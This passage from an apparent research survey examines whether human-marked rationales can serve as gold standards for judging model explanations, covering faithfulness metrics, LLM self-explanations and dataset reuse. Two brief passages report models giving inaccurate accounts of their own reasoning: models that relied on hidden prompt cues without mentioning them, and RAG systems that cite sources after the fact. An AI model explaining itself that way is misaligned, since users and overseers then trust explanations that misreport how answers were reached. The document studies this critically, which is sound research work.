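To deal with such cases, Carton and colleagues measure how much the text affects the prediction. They subtract the model's probability for an empty text from its probability for the full text to get the null difference. Corrected sufficiency is the share of this difference that the rationale recovers by itself, and corrected comprehensiveness is the share that disappears when the rationale is deleted.

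Suppose two models both give a review a 0.95 probability of being positive. For both, the probability falls to 0.88 when the input is only the rationale, and to 0.70 when it is only the rest of the review. Both models therefore have uncorrected scores of 0.93 for sufficiency and 0.25 for comprehensiveness. But one model gives an empty text a 0.60 probability of being positive, and the other gives it 0.10.

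| | Empty text scores 0.60 | Empty text scores 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Null difference | 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |
| Corrected sufficiency | (0.88 − 0.60) / 0.35 = 0.80 | (0.88 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.92 |
| Corrected comprehensiveness | 0.25 / 0.35 = 0.71 | 0.25 / 0.85 = 0.29 |

Deleting the rationale removes most of what the first model gained from the text, but less than a third of what the second model gained. For the comment "makes sense . have a good one .", the null difference is 1 − 0.971, or 0.029. The empty rationale recovers none of this difference, so its sufficiency falls from 0.971 to 0.

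The correction changed several results. In FEVER, deleting the rationale had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but most of that gap came from the model's bias. A similar gap between positive and negative film reviews remained after the correction.

It also removed the tendency for weaker models to have higher sufficiency, so the result for RoBERTa counts less against human rationales than it first appears. Removing text can't lower a model's confidence much if the model is never confident. If its confidence is 0.6 on the full text and 0.5 on an empty text, even an empty rationale has an uncorrected sufficiency of 0.9. However, dividing by such a small null difference can inflate the corrected scores. Carton and colleagues found this with logistic regression on SST, where the probabilities were often between 0.5 and 0.7.

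The scores also changed as RoBERTa trained. Its accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but the scores of the human rationales kept fluctuating, sometimes considerably. The rationales stayed the same throughout, so the fluctuations must have come from changes in the model.

### Training models on rationales alone

A rationale may also score badly because it is unlike the text the model was trained on. RoBERTa was trained on whole sentences, not fragments such as "sits" and "laying". Carton and colleagues therefore compared RoBERTa's accuracy in three setups: trained and tested on full texts, trained on full texts but tested on rationales, and trained and tested on rationales.

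Training on rationales improved accuracy when testing on rationales for four of the six datasets, most clearly for e-SNLI. Some of e-SNLI's poor sufficiency was therefore due to unfamiliar input rather than missing evidence. On four datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with rationales than with full texts in at least one of the two arrangements, presumably because the annotators had removed distracting material.

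Accuracy and sufficiency did not always agree, because a model can become less confident and still make more correct predictions. RoBERTa's uncorrected sufficiency was 0.85 on MultiRC and almost the same on SST, but when Carton and colleagues replaced the full texts with rationales at test time, accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST.

Retraining has its own weakness, because the pattern of marked words can reveal the label. In e-SNLI, annotators of neutral pairs could mark words only in the second sentence, and Carton and colleagues kept the separator between the two sentences. RoBERTa could have learned to label a pair neutral whenever nothing came before the separator, without using the meaning of the marked words. This may explain some of the improvement on e-SNLI.

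Zaidan and colleagues ran a related experiment 13 years earlier. Deleting the rationales from the training reviews hurt their ordinary film-review classifier, but keeping only the rationales hurt it more. Treating each rationale as a separate training example helped only somewhat.

The classifier evidently learned something useful from words the annotator had left unmarked. A faithful explanation of its predictions would include some of those words, and an evaluator who used the rationales as a gold standard would count them as errors. The unmarked words weren't necessarily better evidence, word for word, than the rationales, which were only about a tenth of the text and so gave a classifier far less to learn from.

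Keeping only the rationales hurt Zaidan's classifier but helped RoBERTa on the same kind of reviews, partly because the tests differed. Carton and colleagues tested RoBERTa on reviews already reduced to their rationales. Zaidan's classifier was trained on text that contained almost nothing but rationales, then had to find the evidence in complete reviews.

### Separating redundancy from dependence

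Carton and colleagues also deleted random words from the human rationales, 5% more at each step, and plotted how fast the two corrected scores fell. A deleted word moves from the rationale to the complement, so each deletion can affect both scores.

The two pieces of praise in the review of Mara Lind's film are redundant. If one is moved from the rationale to the complement, the other still supports the label, so sufficiency falls slowly. But comprehensiveness falls fast, because the complement now contains a good reason for the label. The two sentences about the author of *The Glass Harbour* prove that the author was born in Norway only when they are read together. If one is moved to the complement, neither proves it alone, so sufficiency falls fast and comprehensiveness falls slowly.

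| Property of the rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: several words give the same support | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Dependence: words work only together | Falls fast | Falls slowly |
| Irrelevance: many words contribute nothing | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Brevity: few words, each of which matters | Falls fast | Falls fast |

The film reviews, SST and WikiAttack showed redundancy. MultiRC and e-SNLI showed dependence, as expected for tasks where the evidence lies in the relation between two texts. Both of FEVER's scores fell quickly. Carton and colleagues describe this as irrelevance, but by their own definitions it indicates brevity.

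Redundant evidence makes it especially hard to tell from human marks what a model relied on, because the model may have used a good reason that the annotator skipped. The curves cannot show evidence that the annotator never marked, and they describe what is redundant for RoBERTa, which may not be redundant for a human reader.

### How human marks enter a faithfulness score

Researchers can delete words from an input and measure how the model's output changes. Human annotations affect the result if researchers use the average length of the human rationales to decide how many words to delete, even though the test seems to need no annotator.

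Suppose an explanation method is applied to the model that relies on both pieces of praise in the review of Mara Lind's film, and it correctly ranks those eight words above all others, with the praise for the script first. If annotators marked four words on average, researchers delete only the praise for the script, and the comprehensiveness score is 0.02. If annotators marked eight, researchers delete both pieces of praise, and the score is 0.45. The score changes only because the annotators were more thorough, since the model and the explanation are the same in both cases.

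The cut-off can also change which method scores best, because a short one favors methods that rank the single most influential word first, while a long one favors methods that find many useful words. Instructions and marking tools affect how much people mark, so they could affect this supposedly independent score too.

DeYoung and colleagues avoided the problem in their published comparison by averaging over fixed cut-offs. Researchers who instead use the average length of human rationales should also report results at several other lengths.

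### Standards that need no annotator

Rychener and colleagues tried to build a task whose definition determines the right explanation. They started from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, where some passages do not contain the answer. The model must decide whether the passage answers the question. If it does, the sentence containing the answer should matter most, so an explanation method is right if it ranks that sentence first.

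The researchers tested five methods on two models. On SQuAD 2.0, with each method's word scores added up by sentence, they found the right sentence this often:

| Method | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 75% | 91% |
| Smoothed gradients | 61% | 91% |
| Integrated gradients | 67% | 86% |
| LIME, 100 altered texts | 58% | 70% |
| SHAP, 100 altered texts | 55% | 66% |
| Random order | 25% | 25% |

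SHAP is similar to LIME but weights the altered texts differently. LIME might perform better than these results suggest, because running its usual 5,000 altered texts for each explanation would have taken too long.

One objection is that Rychener and colleagues have only replaced the annotators' opinion of what the model should rely on with their own. They reply that deleting the answer sentence makes the question unanswerable, and they tested how the models responded to the deletion. On SQuAD 2.0, the first model's average probability that the passage contained an answer fell by 0.62 when the answer sentence was deleted, but by only 0.03 when the rest of the passage was deleted instead.

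The answer sentence was therefore nearly always sufficient for the model, but often unnecessary. The model's probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1, so an average fall of 0.62 means that in roughly 38% of cases it still predicted that the passage contained an answer after the answer sentence was removed. In those cases, it must have relied on something else, perhaps a sentence on the same subject as the question. A method that picked another sentence may then have correctly identified what the model relied on and still been counted as wrong. The benchmark also depends indirectly on human judgment, because people marked the answers in SQuAD.

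Planting a feature that researchers know the model uses provides a stronger standard. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) does this with partly artificial training data. For example, a researcher could insert the invented word "zorp" into some film reviews and label all of those reviews positive. If the trained model then calls any review containing "zorp" positive, a faithful explanation has to identify that word. Annotators would not mark it, so the faithful explanation would score poorly against human rationales.

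*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* tested explanation methods on planted shortcuts and found that some versions that earlier work had dismissed could do better than the recommended ones. But finding one decisive word may be much easier than explaining a prediction that rests on many weak clues. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises these experiments for covering only extreme cases and introduces a dataset with milder shortcuts. Planted features are therefore best for showing that a method fails, because a method that finds a planted word like "zorp" may still misreport how the model weighs praise against criticism in an ordinary review.

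### When language models explain themselves

Users can now ask a language model why it gave an answer. The model's reply, called a self-explanation, may be a list of important words, a written justification, or an edited text that would have changed the answer. These replies are usually plausible, so they are easy to mistake for accurate reports. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces its self-explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate information about how it reached that answer.

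Brandl and Eberle asked four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to pick out the words behind their answers, then compared these words with human rationales. Agreement was generally lower on long news articles about forced labour than on film-review sentences. On the articles, average kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the model and on which sign of forced labour it had to detect. More accurate models did not necessarily agree more with people. Gemma 3 was among the closest to the human rationales on these articles, although it was less accurate on average than two of the others.

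They also hid words from the models and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell compared with that of the alternative. Overall, hiding the words in a self-explanation had at least as much effect as hiding those in a human rationale, particularly for the first tenth of the words hidden. This suggests that the self-explanations included words that mattered to the models, and that people were not the best judges of which words did.

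Brandl and Eberle also report that self-explanations did better than two standard methods for scoring words. This comparison is less convincing because they hid the words of the self-explanations and human rationales in the order that made the probability fall fastest, but followed the standard methods' own rankings when testing those methods. The effect was weaker when they hid the self-explanations' words in random order.

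Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models on film reviews and e-SNLI. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to change its own answer, and then classified the edited text. The researchers counted an explanation as faithful if the answer changed. They also measured what share of the edits fell inside the human rationales.

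Larger models did better on both measures. With each doubling in size, the answer changed about 12 percentage points more often, and the share of edits inside the human marks rose by about 3 points. But this does not show that agreement with people is a sign of faithfulness, because larger models are better at many things.

A more informative test is to change the prompt and keep the model the same. In one version, Kalyvas and colleagues had each model list the important words before editing them. Compared with the basic prompt, this usually moved the edits closer to the human rationales, but it had no consistent effect on faithfulness:

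| Model and dataset | Edits inside human marks: basic prompt | Edits inside human marks: words listed first | Answer changed: basic prompt | Answer changed: words listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (32B), film reviews | 43% | 60% | 92% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), film reviews | 36% | 46% | 80% | 94% |

Kalyvas and colleagues write that listing the words lowers faithfulness, but in 11 of their 20 comparisons the answer changed more often than with the basic prompt. Their results better support their more cautious statement that listing the words does not consistently improve faithfulness. A researcher could not tell from the better agreement with people alone whether the explanations had become more or less faithful.

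A changed answer is also limited evidence. A model that relied on the director's name could still change its answer when "brilliant" is replaced with "terrible". The edit would show that praise can affect the prediction, but not that the original prediction depended on it. The opposite problem arises when a model gives nearly every input the same label. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) links this behavior to the limits of deletion tests. If a model answers "contradiction" whatever it reads, deleting words will not change its answer, so the test cannot show whether an explanation is good.

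Researchers can also plant a cue in the prompt. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), earlier experiments found that models often relied on hidden cues to the answer without mentioning them in their reasoning, and later work found the same in newer reasoning models. An annotator marking evidence in the original text would not mark the cue, so a self-explanation that omitted the cue could match the human rationale perfectly.

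None of these tests has become a generally accepted standard. Sun notes that they rest on different assumptions and can give different results about faithfulness, which remains an open problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that the existing tests do not suit self-explanations, partly because language models are sensitive to small changes in their input. Even without a good test for faithfulness, agreement with people cannot be used as one.

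### When the output is evidence for a reader

The best defence of the fourth premise is that people often want evidence for an answer and do not need to know how a model reached it. Suppose a fact-checking system confirms that *No Way Out* came out in 1997 and displays two sentences from Wikipedia. A reader checking the claim needs the sentences to establish it, and does not need to know whether the system used them or had learned the date during training.

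Human marks are then a suitable standard, as long as they include the alternative sets of evidence a system might reasonably choose. Jacovi and Goldberg do not dispute this, since they regard plausibility and faithfulness as useful for different purposes. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) also argues that which one matters depends on the application. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) would credit a model that writes convincing rationales with producing rationales, but not with explaining its decisions.

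This defence works only if readers understand what they are looking at. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) examines systems that cite documents as they write, and describes a problem it calls post-rationalization, in which a system reaches an answer first and then finds a citation to fit. Readers who check the cited document lose nothing, but those who don't may assume that the answer came from it and trust the answer more than they should. A heading such as "Evidence for this verdict" would be more accurate than "Why the system reached this verdict".

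Good evidence for a system's past answers is also little help in predicting how it will handle new claims. Suppose the fact-checker has learned to reject any claim containing the word "never", because most such claims in its training data were false. When such a claim is false, the system can still display sentences that refute it, and those sentences will match the ones human annotators marked. An editor deciding whether to publish its verdicts without review would need to know about the shortcut, because the system will also reject true claims that contain "never".

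## Reusing a rationale set on other datasets and tasks

Researchers often apply rationales to texts, labels or questions that the annotators never saw. The case for gold rationales then depends on its fifth premise, that whatever was true of the marks in their original setting is still true in the new one.

Researchers may reuse the rationales themselves by attaching them to new inputs. They may instead reuse a model, for example by training a classifier on film-review rationales and running it on restaurant reviews. Or they may reuse only a conclusion about which explanation method is better, for example by choosing a method for medical records because it did best on film reviews.

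| What has to stay the same | To reuse marks | To reuse a trained model | To reuse a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the label | The label must still be right for every input | Similar words must justify the label | Similar words must justify the label |
| Granularity | Word marks can become sentence marks, but not the reverse | The model picks the units it learned to pick | The marks must be as fine as the explanations |
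| Share of text marked | Changes if the input becomes longer or shorter | The model tends to pick the old share | Must be similar, or the ranking may reverse |
| Exhaustiveness | Nobody has marked any evidence that the new input adds | The model tends to skip what annotators skipped | Must be similar, or the ranking may reverse |
| Balance between labels | Changes when someone corrects the labels | Affects how often the model predicts each label | Affects any average over labels |

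A program can convert a marked phrase, such as "painfully dull", into a sentence-level rationale by selecting the sentence that contains it. It can't recover the phrase from a marked sentence, because the mark doesn't show which words the annotator had in mind.

Researchers usually notice when a trained model transfers badly, because its accuracy drops. They can more easily miss rationale annotations and conclusions that don't apply to the new dataset or task, because the scores still look normal.

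### From captions to photographs

The premises in e-SNLI are captions of photographs. The SNLI-VE dataset replaces each caption with its photograph and keeps the hypotheses and labels. *e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) then adds e-SNLI's existing human explanations to these new pairs.

A photograph contains more information than its caption. *e-ViL* (2021), which revised the dataset, gives an example in which the caption describes a man and woman getting married and the hypothesis places them inside a church. The caption does not specify the location, so the original label is neutral. But other captions of the same photograph mention sunlight and an open-air wedding, so the photograph contradicts the hypothesis.

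Neutral labels are the most likely to be wrong because they depend on what the caption leaves out. Do and colleagues found that 30.6% of 150 neutral labels were wrong, and *e-ViL* reports 38.6% for its own sample. Only about 1% of entailment and contradiction labels were wrong, because they depend on what the caption mentions, which the photograph usually shows too.

The explanations transferred much worse than the labels, which can stay correct after the input changes even when their explanations become useless. Do and colleagues checked 100 sampled pairs and found that, where the label was correct, only 57% of the explanations were relevant to the photograph. One caption describes a man cooking in his apartment, and the hypothesis is that he is cooking. The annotator had written, "Cooking in his apartment is cooking". This explains how one sentence follows from the other, but not what in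 the photograph shows that the man is cooking. By the stricter count in *e-ViL*, 36% of the explanations were incorrect for the photograph, 22% were correct but obviously not the best choice, and 42% were good.

Do and colleagues had three Mechanical Turk workers reannotate each neutral pair in the validation and test data. The workers chose a label, then highlighted words and wrote an explanation, much as in e-SNLI. Only 62% of the pairs stayed neutral, 21% became contradictions, and 17% became entailments. This reduced neutral pairs from about a third of the data to a fifth.

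The new labels were wrong in 12% of a sample of 150, and the new explanations scored 83.5% for relevance. Most of the remaining label errors involved ambiguous pairs, such as whether someone in a photograph looks sad. When three of the researchers labelled 100 pairs themselves, all three agreed on only 54.

None of this was visible in the accuracy scores. A model trained on the uncorrected data scored 73.0% on the old test labels and 73.2% on the new ones, although the second figure is an average over the three labels.

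The training data still had its old neutral labels and explanations, so *e-ViL* used automatic filters to clean it. One filter compared each hypothesis with all five captions of its photograph and removed neutral pairs if the captions strongly suggested another label. This lowered the share of wrong neutral labels from 39% to 24% in a hand-checked sample, but only to 30% in the validation data. Another filter removed explanations with phrases such as "another word for", which refer to the wording of a caption that is no longer there.

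People judged that 82.8% of the explanations in the revised dataset at least weakly justified the answer, compared with 87.9% and 91.4% in two datasets whose explanations people had written for the images. The filters evidently removed many of the worst explanations, but new annotation would have been safer.

### From captions to explanations

Li, Tao and colleagues (2018) built *VQA-E*, a dataset of questions about images with answers and explanations. They made the explanations from captions that people had written without seeing the questions. A program found the caption most similar to each question and answer, turned the question and answer into a statement, and merged the statement with the caption.

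In an invented example, the question is "What is the man playing?", the answer is "tennis", and the caption is "A man in white is playing on a clay court". The merged explanation would be "A man in white is playing tennis on a clay court".

The program discarded explanations that were not similar enough to the question and answer, leaving 41% of the 658,111 question-answer pairs. It kept 90% of the questions beginning "what sport is" but only 4% of those beginning "do you", because captions describe what is visible and rarely help with questions about opinions or common sense. This changed the mix of questions, so a model that explains VQA-E's answers well may not have been tested on difficult ones.

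Li and colleagues had people rate explanations for 2,000 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The merged explanations averaged 4.23 for relevance, compared with 2.72 for the most similar caption and 1.91 for a random one. However, an explanation counted as relevant if readers could infer the answer from it, which was easy with the merged explanations because a program had inserted the answer into them.

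*Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (2020) later reported a less favourable result. People judged that only 66.5% of VQA-E's explanations supported the answers, compared with up to 87.2% for other human explanations in the study. The two results are compatible, because the overall average would still be about 4.2 if two thirds of the explanations scored 5 and the rest averaged 2.7.

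*e-ViL* excludes VQA-E from its benchmark because a model's explanations came within three percentage points of the reference explanations, which suggested that the dataset was essentially solved. But the reference explanations are so weak that a model can match them and still leave about a third of its answers unsupported.

Wiegreffe and Marasović cite problems in e-SNLI-VE and VQA-E as reasons to have people edit, or at least judge, automatically assembled explanations. Checking even a small sample could have revealed them before anyone trained a model on the data.

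### Training on rationales and testing on new data

The simplest way to test transfer is to train a model with and without rationales on one dataset, then measure its accuracy on others. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) trained models on short film-review extracts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). During training, a penalty applied whenever an explanation method gave high importance to words outside the rationale or low importance to words inside it.

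They also replaced the human rationales with a crude substitute, in which a program marked every word that appeared in a sentiment dictionary. The table shows accuracy for two explanation methods with the same penalty. One uses the attention weights in the model's last layer, and the other multiplies each word's gradient by the word's embedding.

| Training | SST extracts | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews | Full film reviews |
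|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Attention, human rationales | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Attention, dictionary | 94.4% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 94.3% |
| Gradients, human rationales | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Gradients, dictionary | 94.5% | 92.0% | 94.1% | 95.8% |

Rationales made almost no difference on new SST extracts but helped on the other datasets. A similar experiment trained models on e-SNLI and tested them on MNLI, which has sentence pairs from more varied sources. The best setting raised the F1 score on MNLI from 46.2 to 55.3.

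The dictionary did about as well as the human rationales, which means that much of the benefit doesn't require anyone to judge why a particular text has its label. But a dictionary marks "interesting" as positive even in "not very interesting", and it was less helpful than the human rationales on artificial sentences designed to test specific skills.

Joshi and colleagues tried 18 combinations of explanation method and penalty, and four did worse on full film reviews than training without rationales. The worst scored 74.7%.

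These averages come from only three training runs each, and the results without rationales varied widely on film reviews. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) repeated much of the experiment with 15 runs and found a smaller gain. Training with attention raised the average F1 on full film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, largely because fewer runs scored poorly.

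They also tested whether the gain came from the model relying on the words people mark. After training, the score for how well the last layer's attention matched the human rationales rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Scores for other explanation methods hardly changed, with one going from 58.5 to 58.4. The model had apparently learned to put its final attention on the marked words while still using other words in earlier layers.

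Ferreira and colleagues then required a close match on a measure that combines attention across all the layers. This time every explanation method they tried on SST showed the model relying more on the marked words, but F1 on new data fell, from 91.0 to 89.6 on full film reviews and from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp. Training on rationales can therefore improve a model's performance on new data without teaching it to rely on the annotators' reasons, so such an improvement isn't evidence that the model uses those reasons.

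### Differences between models and tasks

Kamp and colleagues tested more varied tasks, using six datasets in 14 versions, with rationales covering 1% to 46% of the text. They trained four fairly small language models three times on each version. As in the other experiments, the models saw the rationales only during training.

Kamp and colleagues tested transfer on sentences about controversial topics such as the minimum wage. Annotators had originally marked the stretches of text that made an argument. Kamp and colleagues used these marks as rationales for a new label, which recorded whether the sentence contained an argument. This reuse is unusually safe because a sentence contains an argument exactly when some part of it makes one.

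The models were tested on topics they had seen in training and on new ones. The F1 scores with rationales are calculated here from the reported ratios.

| Model | Same topics, without rationales | Same topics, with rationales | New topics, without rationales | New topics, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Pythia | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
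| GPT-Neo | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

For BERT, rationales removed most of the performance gap between familiar and new topics. The other three models did slightly worse on new topics with rationales than without them, although they had the same texts and rationales as BERT. Someone who tested only BERT would have concluded that rationales help models transfer to new topics.

The average result improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version. The improvement was consistent across training runs in only 10, by the researchers' criterion. On SST and e-SNLI, rationales changed each model's score by at most about 3%.

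### Pooled and stricter marks

Kamp and colleagues also compared the union of three people's marks in HateXplain with the intersection. They concluded that the union was more useful for training, because it mostly produced larger improvements over the same model trained without rationales.

The absolute scores do not support this conclusion. Both versions have the same texts and labels, so a model trained without rationales should score about the same on both. Yet ModernBERT's F1 without rationales was 0.50 in the pooled experiment and 0.55 in the stricter one, presumably because of chance differences between training runs.

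| Model | Improvement, pooled | Improvement, stricter | Final F1, pooled | Final F1, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1% | −1% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ModernBERT | 22% | 14% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Pythia | 7% | 3% | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| GPT-Neo | 2% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The models trained on stricter marks ended up with equal or slightly higher scores. The pooled marks seem better only because the models trained on them started from lower scores. This doesn't show that stricter marks are better either, since differences this small could easily be due to chance. Pooled marks may still be the better gold standard for scoring explanations, but that depends on how complete they are, which accuracy doesn't measure.

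### Models that write explanations for unfamiliar tasks

In 2018, Camburu and colleagues trained a model on e-SNLI to produce a label together with a free-text explanation, then checked 100 of its explanations on each of two other datasets of sentence pairs. When the label was right, the explanation was correct 31% of the time on one dataset and 2% on the other.

Later results are better because language models have improved greatly since then. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained T5-Large and OLMo-7B, then tested them on 19 unfamiliar datasets that involved judging sentence pairs, checking facts, and detecting false statements in machine-written summaries. They trained some models on e-SNLI's human-written explanations and others on e-FEVER's, which GPT-3 wrote.

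People rated some of the explanations on three of the datasets, but only where the model had chosen the right label. A separate program also rated them, and both ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Explanations used in training | Rating by people | Rating by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 64 per label from e-SNLI | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| T5 | All of e-SNLI | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| T5 | All of e-FEVER | 0.65 | 0.31 |
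| OLMo | 128 per label from e-SNLI | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| OLMo | All of e-SNLI | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| OLMo | All of e-FEVER | 0.66 | 0.31 |

In human ratings, T5 did as well when trained on 64 well-chosen explanations per label as when trained on all of e-SNLI. OLMo did much worse when trained on all of e-SNLI than when trained on a few hundred examples. Yang and colleagues suggest that so much training on one dataset made the model forget more general skills. A larger set of human explanations can therefore make a model worse at explaining examples from other datasets or tasks.

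The explanations got worse as the new task got further from e-SNLI. The program gave explanations from T5 trained on all of e-SNLI an average rating of 0.44 for sentence pairs, 0.29 for fact-checking and 0.20 for summaries.

The rating program also involved reuse, because it had learned from judgments of explanations for the sentence pairs that e-SNLI covers. It rated T5's explanations far higher when T5 had been trained on e-SNLI than on e-FEVER (0.52 to 0.31), while people rated them almost equally (0.68 to 0.65). The program may have scored the e-SNLI explanations higher partly because they sounded like the ones it had learned from. Its ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.48), so some of the apparent decline on fact-checking and summaries may also be due to the program.

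Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that training with rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks. GPT-3.5 generated those rationales, so the result is weak evidence about human ones.

### Why average agreement scores mislead

Benchmarks encourage people to average a method's agreement with human rationales over several datasets, which makes sense only if a given score means much the same on each. Ferreira and colleagues' results show how this assumption can fail. They took one kind of model, trained on SST without rationales, and compared explanations of its predictions with three sets of sentiment rationales. A higher score means the explanation method ranked the marked words higher, and a random order would score about 50.

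| Rationales | Attention | Gradients times input |
|---|---|---|
| SST, derived from phrase ratings | 35.6 | 50.7 |
| Full film reviews, passages marked by people | 70.0 | 58.1 |
| Yelp reviews, marked for the study | 51.9 | 51.5 |
| Average | 52.5 | 53.4 |

Attention did far worse than the other method on SST and far better on full film reviews, so their similar averages don't show that they are equally good. Adding a second dataset like the film reviews would put attention ahead, 56.9 to 54.6, with no change to either method. The datasets differ in their texts as well as their annotation rules, so the marks may not be the whole cause of the reversal. Chiang and Lee found a reversal with the texts held constant, though it did not recur on CoS-E.

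Differences in exhaustiveness can cause the same problem. In the earlier example of a partly marked film review, the method that found all the evidence had an F1 of 1 against the exhaustive marks and 0.56 against the partial ones, while the method that found only the marked part had the reverse. The two methods tie at 0.78 when their scores are averaged over one exhaustive dataset and one partial one. With three partial datasets and one exhaustive one, the incomplete method wins by 0.89 to 0.67, so the result depends on which datasets the benchmark includes.

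The share of text marked also affects scores. On Kamp's version of SST, where 46% of the words are marked, selecting every word gives an F1 of about 0.63. On another of Kamp's datasets, where 7% are marked, it gives about 0.13. An average over datasets with dense marks therefore favors methods that select a lot of text.

Dividing each score by a simple baseline doesn't solve this. Kamp and colleagues trained BERT to predict which words people had marked in HateXplain, and compared it with a baseline that always picks the most common label for a word. BERT's F1 was 15% higher than the baseline's on the pooled marks and only 4% higher on the stricter ones. But the baseline scored 0.86 on the stricter marks, so even a perfect model could have gained only 16%. BERT achieved about 28% of the possible improvement on the pooled marks and 25% on the stricter ones.

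It is better to report results for each dataset separately, alongside the scores of a random selection and a second human annotator. If one method does better on datasets with different annotation rules, its advantage is more likely to hold elsewhere. If the better method changes between datasets, researchers should find out why before recommending either. They should also report each label separately, because datasets may differ in the proportion of labels that people can justify by marking text.

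### Can FEVER judge explanations of sentiment?

Suppose a developer wants to choose the better of two methods for highlighting the words behind a film-review classifier's predictions. FEVER has rationales for about 136,000 claims, compared with 1,800 film reviews in Zaidan's dataset. Could the developer choose the method that agrees better with FEVER?

A marked sentence in FEVER supports or refutes a claim, while marked words in a film review express an opinion. The sentence "It was released on July 1, 1997" may settle a claim, but it wouldn't help anyone judge whether a film is good. FEVER's marks therefore can't be applied to reviews, and the developer could at most reuse a conclusion about which method is better.

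FEVER's rationales also have the wrong granularity. If its annotators marked a 20-word sentence and a method correctly picks the three decisive words, recall is 3/20, or 0.15, and F1 is 0.26. A method that selects the whole sentence has an F1 of 1. The developer could avoid this by adding up the word scores in each sentence and testing only whether a method finds the right sentence. But then a method that explains the negative label of "The acting is fine but the story is painfully dull" with "fine" would score as well as one that picks "painfully dull".

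FEVER's annotations are also incomplete, and its evidence lacks the redundancy that Carton and colleagues found in film reviews. A method that is good at finding a single decisive sentence may be poor at finding several passages of praise in a film review.

Label balance matters less here because the developer can score supported and refuted claims separately. But neither label corresponds to "positive" or "negative", so a good score on refuted claims is not evidence of good performance on negative reviews.

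In the scores that DeYoung and colleagues published, LIME matched FEVER's rationales better than attention did, but it matched the rationales for film reviews less well. A developer who relied on FEVER to choose between them would therefore have picked the worse method for matching people's reasons for sentiment.

The developer can still use FEVER to check whether a method finds a relevant sentence in a long text, which may help reject a very poor method. To choose between two reasonable methods, the developer would do better to have people mark some reviews. At the pace and pay of ERASER's second round, two readers could exhaustively mark 100 reviews in about 17 hours for about $140.

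### What documentation has to include

The developer could make this check only because researchers have studied FEVER and the film reviews closely. For most datasets, later users have to rely on the documentation. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend a datasheet that records each constraint on the annotators, whether a valid explanation must meet it, and how it might affect training and evaluation. For example, e-SNLI's annotators had to write explanations that made sense without the original sentences. Unless the documentation notes that this was only a rule for collecting the data, later researchers might treat it as a requirement for every good explanation.

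For someone who wants to reuse a rationale set, the documentation should include:

| Information | What a later user can check |
|---|---|
| Label definitions, and who chose the labels | Whether the labels mean the same in the new setting |
| Exact instructions, worked examples and marking tool | What units people marked, and whether they had to find everything |
| Each annotator's marks, and the rule for combining them | Whether pooled or stricter marks would suit the new purpose |
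| Share of text marked, for each label | Whether scores are comparable with those on another dataset |
| Results of a completeness check on a sample | How often an unmarked word may be a good reason |
| Source and original purpose of each part, and any later filtering | Whether people wrote the explanations for these inputs |
| Language, licence and any withdrawal of the data | Whether the data suit the new use and may lawfully be reused |

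Only about two thirds of the papers that Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed specified a licence, and fewer than half used a common permissive one. All but one of the datasets were in English. Wiegreffe and Marasović left out BeerAdvocate, a well-known collection of beer reviews, because it has been retracted.

If parts of a dataset have different origins, the documentation should describe each part separately. In Do and colleagues' version of e-SNLI-VE, people wrote the neutral explanations in the test data for photographs, but those in the training data for captions. A researcher who didn't know this might blame a model for failing to mention the photograph, even though its training explanations never did.
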